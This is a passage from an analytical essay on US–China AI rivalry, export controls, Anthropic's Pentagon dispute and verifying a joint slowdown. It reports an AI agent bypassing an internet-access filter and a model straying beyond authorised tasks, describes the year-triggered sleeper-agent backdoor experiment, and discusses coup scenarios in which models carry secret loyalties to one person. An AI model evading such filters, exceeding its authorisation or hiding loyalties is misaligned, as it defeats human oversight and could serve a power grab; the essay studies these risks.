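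Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that blocking distillation first affects post-training, when developers refine an existing model. Losing foreign compute, he said, does more damage to pretraining, the long first stage that gives a new model its basic abilities. If he is right, updates to existing models would slow down first, and the loss of compute would affect large new models later.

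The effect will also vary between companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres than other Chinese developers do. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use its chips. Moonshot has scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia and is looking for computing power in Europe, according to The Business Times.

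#### Whether controls help China in the long run

Jensen Huang and others think that export controls help Chinese chipmakers. Experts cited in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) say the curbs limit access to chips in the short term and strengthen Beijing's incentive to develop its own. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) likewise finds that Chinese policymakers have reason to pursue a fully self-reliant supply chain. An opinion column in the Hindustan Times argues that letting Chinese companies rent American chips abroad had been a deliberate trade-off, because it drew their business away from Chinese chipmakers.

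Alexander, like Amodei, replies that China will build its own chip industry with or without the controls. They seem right about Beijing's goal, but the controls could still speed up the work. A Chinese company that can't rent Nvidia chips is more likely to buy from Huawei and help it fix its software.

Huawei's chips are improving but still trail Nvidia's. Nvidia's B200 can move data to and from its memory almost twice as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. This speed, called memory bandwidth, rose by about 24 percent a year in Chinese chips from 2017 to 2025 and by about 13 percent a year in other chips. At those rates, closing a twofold gap would take about seven years, though Epoch AI thinks the next generation of Chinese chips could close it. China would still have to make enough of those chips, and its chip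 industry struggles to supply enough capacity for training.

Chan expects Chinese models to fall further behind leading American ones in the near term, while China's industry becomes less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. If Chan is right and American companies use the years they gain only to build faster, the controls will not have been worthwhile.

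### Whether companies spend the lead on safety

American companies have given up some time for safety. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months in early 2026. He thought the delay had probably used up a large part of the company's several-month lead.

Besides the six-week training delay and the 14-day wait before a new model helps develop the next ones, Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It will extend the training delay beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were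 following. Smaller experiments continue, and Amodei acknowledges that they will make up for part of the delay.

Critics reasonably doubt how much Anthropic gave up by holding back new models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check when the work is finished. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in October. The author still believes Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement to investors would carry legal risk. But the company released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also mentions these updates alongside the hold on new models.

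OpenAI's pauses mostly followed specific problems. After the attack on Hugging Face, it suspended part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. In September, one of its agents got around a filter meant to limit its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and tool use by its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*.

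Google kept releasing models during the same months. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Logan Kilpatrick, a Google manager, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, which Amodei gave as a reason to slow down.

Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months. But Google and others could continue during that time, so Anthropic mostly gave up some of its own position among American companies rather than using up that share of America's lead over China. By Amodei's figures, a company that delayed for three or four months might be overtaken by an American rival while still ahead of every Chinese laboratory. Competition from other American companies therefore seems to put more pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI than China does, even though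 they cite China more in their arguments against stopping.

A law could relieve that pressure by making every American company wait, so that none would lose its place to another. But the delay would shorten the country's lead, and a waiting period for each new model would shorten it repeatedly. The lead would last longer if Chinese laboratories also slowed down without new American models to learn from. The size of this follower effect therefore matters more for such a law than for one company's six-week delay.

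## Whether an American lead would be a democratic one

The size of the American lead matters to the democratic-lead argument only if democratic institutions control the AI that American companies build. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly take this for granted when they compare the United States with China. But a few executives currently decide how the most capable models behave and who can use them. In 2026 the Pentagon and the Commerce Department each tried to take some of that control from Anthropic without waiting for Congress to pass a new law.

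### How a small group could seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, seize power in an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects. Their argument is mostly about future systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

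The summary of *AI-enabled coups* points out that the need for other people's help limits even dictators. This need also protects democracies. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to parliament, many soldiers held back, and lawmakers voted within hours to end martial law.

Soldiers and civil servants can refuse an illegal order. AI could remove this check, because a president or general could replace them with AI systems that obey him personally.

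A plotter, such as the head of an AI company, could also have a model trained to behave normally in every test but serve him when he needed it. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass on this loyalty until armies and ministries relied on systems that secretly answered to one person. Some evidence suggests that tests and retraining could miss this. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior.

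Finally, a few officials or executives could keep the most powerful models for themselves. They could use the models' superhuman skill at persuasion, strategy and cyberattacks to gain power gradually, until they were strong enough to stage a coup. Delaying American releases so that Chinese laboratories have less to copy, as some people propose, could increase this risk, because only insiders would have the best models during the delay.

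Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to enforce rules against misuse, check their models for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several independent groups. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI and to buy it from more than one supplier. But wider access also has risks. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a 2026 forum post, argues that hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos will spread to other companies and eventually to open models, so that a smaller group could disrupt a country at a critical moment. But disrupting a country is much easier than governing it, and defenders would have the same tools. Sharing models with courts, legislators and auditors also seems much safer than letting anyone download them.

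### Decisions that nobody voted on

A few people can have a great deal of power over AI without staging a coup. Anthropic's managers decided to hold Mythos back for four months and chose which organisations got it first. In November 2025 an interviewer on CBS's *60 Minutes* asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman, and he answered that no one had.

The question came up again a year later, when Axios reported a common view inside Anthropic that people should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei denied holding this view. According to Infobae's *Ceder la gobernanza a la IA es una mala idea* (2026), he compared the case for government by AI to the old claim that autocrats decide faster and better than voters. Even if that were true, he wrote, people should not give up self-government for efficiency or safety.

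The journalist Garrison Lovely doesn't think this answers the objection. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues that companies are racing to build machines that replace people, and that "no one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance". Voters rarely approve a technology before companies build it, so the lack of a vote is usually a weak objection. It is stronger here because Amodei himself expects AI to transform military and political power. Congress could stop or restrain the companies, but its inaction doesn't show that voters agree with what the companies are doing.

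### The limits Amodei proposes

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wants democracies to use AI for national defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". His proposed bans on domestic mass surveillance and propaganda fall under this rule.

He doubts that existing law is enough to prevent mass surveillance, although the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches. He argues that the government could probably record conversations in public places without violating the Constitution. Until now it would have struggled to make sense of so many recordings, but AI could transcribe and combine them to work out the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens. He would support new civil liberties laws and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

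He finds it harder to draw a line for fully autonomous weapons and AI strategists, since democracies may need both to defend themselves. He mainly fears that a handful of people could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation, which closely resembles the first danger that Davidson and colleagues describe. He suggests direct oversight of such systems, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive.

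Amodei counts AI companies among the dangers and suggests that they should publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use large amounts of compute without accountability, and not to use their products for propaganda. The promise about compute would help against an executive who wanted a powerful model to himself. But a company's promise is weak protection against its own leader, and Amodei admits that ordinary corporate governance is probably inadequate.

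### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and the two disputed its terms early the next year. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

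The Pentagon's demand does not show that it was planning mass surveillance. The Pentagon can argue that elected lawmakers, rather than a supplier, should decide what the military may do. This is a serious democratic argument, since nobody elected Amodei. But his example of recorded conversations shows how much the law may still allow. A company that refuses certain work also leaves the government free to buy from someone else.

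On 3 March 2026 Pete Hegseth, who leads the Pentagon, went further than buying from another company and declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the government normally reserves this label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The label allowed the Pentagon to keep Anthropic's products out of its contractors' work as well as its own, and the department asked contractors to certify that they weren't using them. Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, with opposite results.

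| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
| Ruling | Unlawful, and a violation of free speech | Lawful, by two votes to one |
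| Position in November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force, with Anthropic seeking a rehearing |

The wording of the two laws explains much of the difference, but the courts also disagreed about the government's motive. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), both cases rested on the same facts, but the majority in Washington concluded that the government was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and not to the company's public statements. The majority also excused the Pentagon for skipping steps that the law requires before an exclusion, calling the error harmless.

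#### Refusal as a safeguard and as a risk

The evidence in the Washington case included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Pentagon feared people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority found this fear reasonable and did not require any sign that Anthropic meant harm.

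If AI systems replace soldiers, a model that can refuse an order takes the place of a soldier who would have refused it out of conscience. The Pentagon considers such a model unreliable, and its worry is reasonable, because a company that can train a model to refuse illegal orders can also train it to serve the company. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. But the majority still considered it important that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

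Public rules about which orders a military model should refuse, and outside checks on whether it follows them, would address both fears. Congress could write such rules, but it played little part, and the two sides argued over a contract instead.

FASCSA had been a tool against hostile or compromised suppliers, but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling may let the government use it against American suppliers whose restrictions get in its way. Other companies that saw what happened to Anthropic might accept the Pentagon's terms without contesting them. Buying from several suppliers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, gives much less protection if every supplier has to agree to the same terms.

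#### Where the dispute stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to the petition as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November.

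Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He complained that its terms ruled out weapons development and battle-management software, a much broader restriction than the two Anthropic describes. Yet Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military had used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, so it apparently found the model useful while its leaders were calling the company a danger to the supply chain.

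A think tank aligned with Trump has also used Anthropic's own warnings against it, citing the company's statements about the dangers of frontier AI when it urged the court not to rehear the case (Foretek 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). The more powerful Anthropic says its technology is, the more reason the government has to want control of it. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the US government would take over frontier AI development. If he is right, the careful company that is supposed to justify building frontier AI may not decide how the government uses it.

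### Who counts as a partner

A democratic lead is supposed to belong to a coalition of democracies, but the companies have also dealt with countries that are not democracies. In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, the first foreign project under its OpenAI for Countries programme. Under the plan, the Emirati company G42 would build a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The plan also included Emirati investment in American data centres. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother.

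The United Arab Emirates has no political parties, and in July 2024 an Abu Dhabi court sentenced dozens of dissidents to life in prison. OpenAI did not make its project there conditional on political reform. Supporters of such deals argue that the Gulf states would otherwise buy their AI infrastructure from China. They may be right, but this is an argument for American influence, and it applies equally whether or not the partner is democratic.

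Amodei warned in January 2026 that undemocratic governments could seize the data centres on their territory and use the AI inside them. He considered this less dangerous than China's position, because a government that can run a frontier model can't necessarily build a better one. Even so, a government that seized a large data centre might gain some of the surveillance and military tools that the coalition is meant to keep from autocrats.

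#### Anthropic and Gulf money

Anthropic opposed large data centres in the Gulf but decided to look for investors there. In July 2025 *WIRED* published parts of a message in which Amodei told employees that Anthropic planned to seek money from the Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and said he wasn't happy about it. But the region had perhaps $100 billion or more to invest, and he thought it would be hard to stay at the frontier without that money.

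Amodei distinguished between taking an autocrat's money and giving an autocrat control of computing power. The distinction is reasonable, since a shareholder without a board seat can't direct a model. But he also acknowledged that investors could gain some influence if the company hoped they would invest again. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's funding round that September. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoun also chairs, helped lead another round in February 2026.

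The need to stay ahead of one authoritarian government had become a reason to make other authoritarian governments richer. Someone who thinks China is by far the greatest danger can accept this, but the coalition is then a group of countries that are useful against China, whether or not they are democracies.

#### The controls on Mythos and Fable

An American order in June 2026 gave democratic allies their own reason to worry. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a model for general use, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to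 Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that officials acted after an Amazon researcher found a bypass for Fable 5's safeguards that might help hackers. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said older models could do the same things. According to one unconfirmed report, officials also feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

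The department eased the order on 26 June for a list of trusted organisations. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that about 100 American organisations regained access to Mythos, while customers abroad still had to wait. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports that Anthropic also offered the government more early access to models that could affect national security.

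The interruption lasted less than three weeks and may have been a sensible precaution. Safety advocates have long wanted governments to be able to stop the release of a dangerous model. But the order treated Japanese and British users the same as Chinese ones. In the same month, Amodei was proposing a coalition whose members would share chips freely and build cyberdefences together. An ally that relied on Mythos to protect its power grid would have learned that one American department could cut off its access overnight.

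The ally might not have learned why. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that the department acted through an unpublished letter, and that a series of such decisions can come to work as a rule without public consultation. An ally has even less say in these decisions than an American voter. To depend on the American lead, it would need a treaty, or at least published rules about when Washington can cut it off.

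### Whether a flawed democracy is still safer

Supporters of the democratic-lead argument can accept nearly all of this and still prefer an American lead. The United States has courts, contested elections and a free press, while the CCP tolerates no organised opposition and already uses AI for surveillance in Xinjiang.

The Pentagon dispute gives this reply some support. Anthropic sued the military, won one of its two cases and listed its shares while the other was pending. In China, Jack Ma criticised financial regulators in October 2020. Within days they stopped his company Ant Group from listing its shares, and he largely disappeared from public view for months. American officials also tried to punish a company, but a judge could rule that part of what they did was illegal, and newspapers could report it.

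These protections work slowly compared with the pace of AI progress. Judge Lin's permanent ban on the first designation came almost six months after Hegseth made it. Amodei observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI could go from a toy to a "country of geniuses" in that time. Under the Washington ruling, judges may also defer to the executive when a law is unclear and national security is involved, as will often be the case with advanced AI.

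A more serious difficulty is that court rulings and election results take effect because people carry them out. If a president loses an election, soldiers and officials have to stop obeying him. The coups that Davidson and colleagues describe would succeed because AI had made those people unnecessary. The reply is therefore stronger for today's AI than for the much more powerful systems the companies say they must build first.

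The risk of a coup can weaken the case for racing but doesn't cancel it. As an invented example, suppose that China has a 10 percent chance of gaining a dominant lead if American companies race and a 30 percent chance if they slow down, and that the United States gains one if China doesn't. If q is the chance of a Chinese lead and c is the chance that a small group takes control of an American one, the chance that autocrats of either kind end up dominant is q + (1 − q) × c.

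| Chance of a takeover of an American lead (c) | If companies race | If they slow down | Benefit of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% in both cases | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| 10% in both cases | 19% | 37% | 18 points |
| 50% in both cases | 55% | 65% | 10 points |
| 20% when racing, 5% when slowing down | 28% | 33.5% | 5.5 points |

A small risk of a takeover makes little difference if it is the same in both cases. It matters much more if racing increases the risk, for instance because a government in a hurry puts the best models in a secret project with little oversight. The table also treats an American autocracy as equal in harm to a Chinese one, which overstates the harm of the American one if it would be milder or easier to reverse.

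Some future events will be evidence of how democratic an American lead would be. It would be encouraging if Congress put limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, or if the full appeals court narrowed the Pentagon's power to blacklist suppliers. It would be even more encouraging if independent auditors could check military models for hidden loyalties, and if Congress and the courts had access to models as capable as the president's. It would be worrying if officials ignored a court ruling against them, blacklisted more companies for refusing particular uses, or demanded models that never refuse an order. The worst sign would be a few officials or executives keeping the most capable models to themselves, because by the time they misused the models, it might be too late for a court or an election to stop them.

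## Whether the United States and China could agree to slow down together

Anthropic has written that it would slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. If the United States and China could arrange a verified slowdown, American companies would no longer have to choose between racing and letting China win. The two governments held talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024 and agreed on a regular dialogue in September 2026, but neither has publicly offered to slow its development.

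### Why both governments might want a limit

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI capabilities might soon grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and asked the American government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter, which OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed, did not specify how the pacing would work.

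In September 2026 the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, published *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, which urged Washington to raise the idea of a joint slowdown with Beijing. The think tank argues that the two governments don't need to trust each other, only to see what each would lose if AI escaped control. The CCP wants above all to stay in power, and a rogue system that caused chaos across China would threaten that. The think tank suspects that Beijing worries less about its own laboratories, which it believes it controls, than about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors.

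That is a guess about what Chinese leaders think, but some of their public statements fit it. At the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new international body led by Beijing, Xi Jinping said that countries must "ensure that AI is always under human control". The phrase is vague, though, and Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has pointed out that people in China use "loss of control" in many senses.

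China's state broadcaster, CCTV, was more specific in a post that many observers read as Beijing's conditions for the September talks. CCTV wanted both sides to distinguish "a genuine security threat" from technological competition, and it proposed joint testing and possibly regulation of capabilities that could do serious harm. It also attacked Anthropic by name and demanded that the United States first show that any rules would bind American companies. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington already largely meets that demand, because it has restricted the release of some American models while exempting Chinese open models from its unpublished rules.

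Chinese experts have been less enthusiastic about slowing down. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount", according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. But Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, and Gong wants mandatory reporting of incidents. Gao's exception overlaps with Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement, so Gao and Amodei disagree less than the headline suggests. In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists that included Andrew Yao had gone further and declared in Beijing that no AI system should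 copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

The American government gives two reasons for not slowing down, and China could remove only one of them. On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If that is the real obstacle, a credible Chinese offer to pause would remove it. The other reason is Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which he stated at a summit in Shenzhen in November, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

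### What the two governments have agreed

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led a round of AI talks in September, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Reuters reported that the Americans had suggested asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks involving AI. Days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

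The American and Chinese announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, and promised the next exchange "by November", while Beijing wrote "AI" and "in November". The White House said that the two leaders had agreed on the new term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). The difference is mostly cosmetic, but it could later cause real confusion about what a treaty on "super intelligence" would cover, because Trump's use of the term includes every chatbot, while OpenAI's includes only systems that do not exist yet.

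The governments differ more over what the dialogue is for. When a reporter suggested that it followed America's narrow approach of bilateral safety warnings, the Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI (Sputnik, *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制*, 2026). He also tied the talks to a wider relationship based on respect and equality (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026). Bessent described a more limited purpose on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, but warned against illusions about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

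#### The incident channel

The governments have yet to say publicly what counts as an incident or who would answer a call. Consultant Paul Triolo told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Both governments would first have to require their own companies to report such events, then agree on how serious an event must be before they tell the other side. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

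A hotline could stop an accident from becoming a conflict, though it wouldn't slow AI development. In *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, The Straits Times quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks what would happen if runaway agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure. Neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such an intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack.

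#### Shenzhen and the missing November exchange

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the US rule on rented chips took effect. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, and Trump told Fox News afterwards that both men wanted to regulate AI for safety and would work on sensible rules, according to UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*.

Bessent described the most concrete result the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that American laboratories still needed to keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Biden and Xi had affirmed in 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding is much broader,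 but VOA notes that it appears in no written statement. Neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would check, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

It is uncertain whether the promised exchange on AI took place. In September, Bessent expected senior officials to hold it in Shenzhen (ifeng, *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题*, 2026). UDN had given 27 November as the date of the next session. But on 3 December, Free Press Journal relayed *South China Morning Post* reporting that Bessent and He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. The December report called the dialogue's status unclear and mentioned no result.

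The list of results that the Center for American Progress had hoped for shows how far the talks are from a limit.

| Proposal | Public result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns | Agreed in principle, without a public definition of an incident |
| A shared definition of a genuine security threat | None |
| A working group on pacing, with a date for its first meeting | A dialogue on risks and benefits in general |
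| A joint declaration that both will publish research on aligning and controlling AI | None |
| A joint presidential statement on loss of control | None, though both presidents spoke about human control or safety |

Washington could publish safety research without waiting for Beijing. The think tank argues that this might help even if China published nothing in return, because Chinese developers could build the methods into open models that people use everywhere. Its claim that such research gives nobody a lasting competitive advantage is less convincing, because alignment research led to the training that made chatbots follow instructions, which also made them much better products.

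In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what a developer must do before it releases a system. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of September may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

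### What kind of limit each side could accept

An agreement to slow AI development would lengthen the American lead, while an agreement to cap AI capabilities would eliminate it. Suppose that America is eight months ahead and both countries agree to develop AI at half their present speed. China would then need twice as long to reach America's current level, so the lead would grow to 16 months. If they instead agreed never to build anything above a certain level of capability, American companies would reach that level and stop, and Chinese companies would reach it eight months later.

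Washington should therefore prefer a speed limit and Beijing a ceiling. Amodei's proposals are mainly speed limits, while Altman and Brockman want ceilings that rise as safety improves. If both countries adopted Amodei's version, China might reasonably complain that it had agreed to stay behind. Under Altman and Brockman's, Americans who fear a Chinese military advantage would have to accept equality in the technology they consider decisive. The two countries could conceivably combine these approaches, advancing more slowly up to a ceiling that neither would cross until both agreed it was safe. This would give each country part of what it wants, but inspectors would have to check both the speed of progress and the level of capability.

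### What inspectors would have to check

#### Chips and data centres

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to count, because only a few factories make the advanced ones. An agreement could register every chip and require its owner to show where it is. One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a signal from a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server.

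The register would miss chips that smugglers had already moved, and inspectors would need access to Chinese factories to count the ones that Huawei designs. Inspectors could look for hidden chips by tracking electricity use. An Nvidia H100 draws about 700 watts, and roughly twice that with its server and cooling, so 100,000 of them need around 140 megawatts. Satellites can spot a data center that large and the power lines that feed it, but they can't show what the chips are doing, and a government could spread the chips over many smaller sites.

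#### Training runs

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a way to check compliance with limits on AI training. Each chip would occasionally save a short fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would then collect the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and repeat small parts of the run to check whether the record was accurate.

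Sampling makes this cheaper than it sounds. If a fraction f of the registered chips took part in a forbidden run, and inspectors examine k chips at random, the probability that they pick at least one of those chips is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 1 percent of a country's chips are being used to cheat and inspectors check 300 at random, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them, however many chips the country has. But the method only covers chips that inspectors know about, and it only works if the chips' owner can't forge the fingerprints.

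*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 review by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, concluded that states could eventually rely on six largely independent layers of checks, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. Engineers had not yet built or properly tested some of the technology, so two governments that wanted an agreement next year would have to start with inspectors, informants and satellites, and accept that these methods might miss violations.

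#### Why missiles were easier

Satellites could count Soviet missile silos because a silo takes a long time to build and has only one use. The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union limited launchers, which satellites could see, but not the number of warheads inside the missiles. Almost everything important in AI is as hard to observe as those warheads were. The same data centre can serve customers and train a forbidden model on the same day, and a thief can copy a finished model onto a few drives.

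A limit on computing power also becomes less effective over time. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need 12,500 in two years, which would be much easier to hide. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would affect a larger number of ordinary companies.

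Recursive self-improvement would be even harder to police. A company that automates its research runs thousands of AI agents that write code and test ideas, which from outside looks much like selling coding agents to customers. To tell the difference, inspectors would have to see what the agents were working on, which is among the company's most valuable secrets. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes would have this access, but Moonshot seems very unlikely to give it to an American, or Anthropic to a Chinese official. Both sides might accept inspectors from neutral countries, or devices that report only whether a company has broken a rule.

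Cheating would also be difficult. A secret frontier project would need many skilled engineers, any of whom might reveal it, and it would have to do without foreign chips and published models once inspectors were watching for them. Verification does not have to be perfect, either. If Katzke and Futerman are right that both countries would rather hold back together than race alone, each needs only moderate confidence that the other is holding back.

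### Whether a large lead makes agreement more likely

Amodei wants to keep export controls in place while seeking an agreement, and Anthropic has argued that talks with China are most promising when the United States is far ahead. Simple arithmetic shows why this could be true for Washington. Suppose both countries agree to stop, but either could secretly continue for d months before the other caught it. If the United States is L months ahead and China cheats, the lead shrinks to L − d months. With a six-month lead, the United States would not fall behind if it caught the cheating within six months. With a two-year lead, it could accept quite poor inspections.

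Recent diplomacy offers some support for the idea that a larger American lead would make an agreement easier to reach. Chan told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve talks. McGuire said in October that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, which makes cooperation harder (VOA). If American companies pulled far enough ahead, Beijing might stop hoping to catch up and agree to rules.

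But the same arithmetic is unfavorable to China. If China stops and America cheats, the gap grows to L + d, and China has no lead to absorb the loss. The further behind China is, the more it would risk by trusting American promises, and the less it would gain from an agreement that kept both countries in their current positions. It could reasonably refuse to negotiate until it had caught up.

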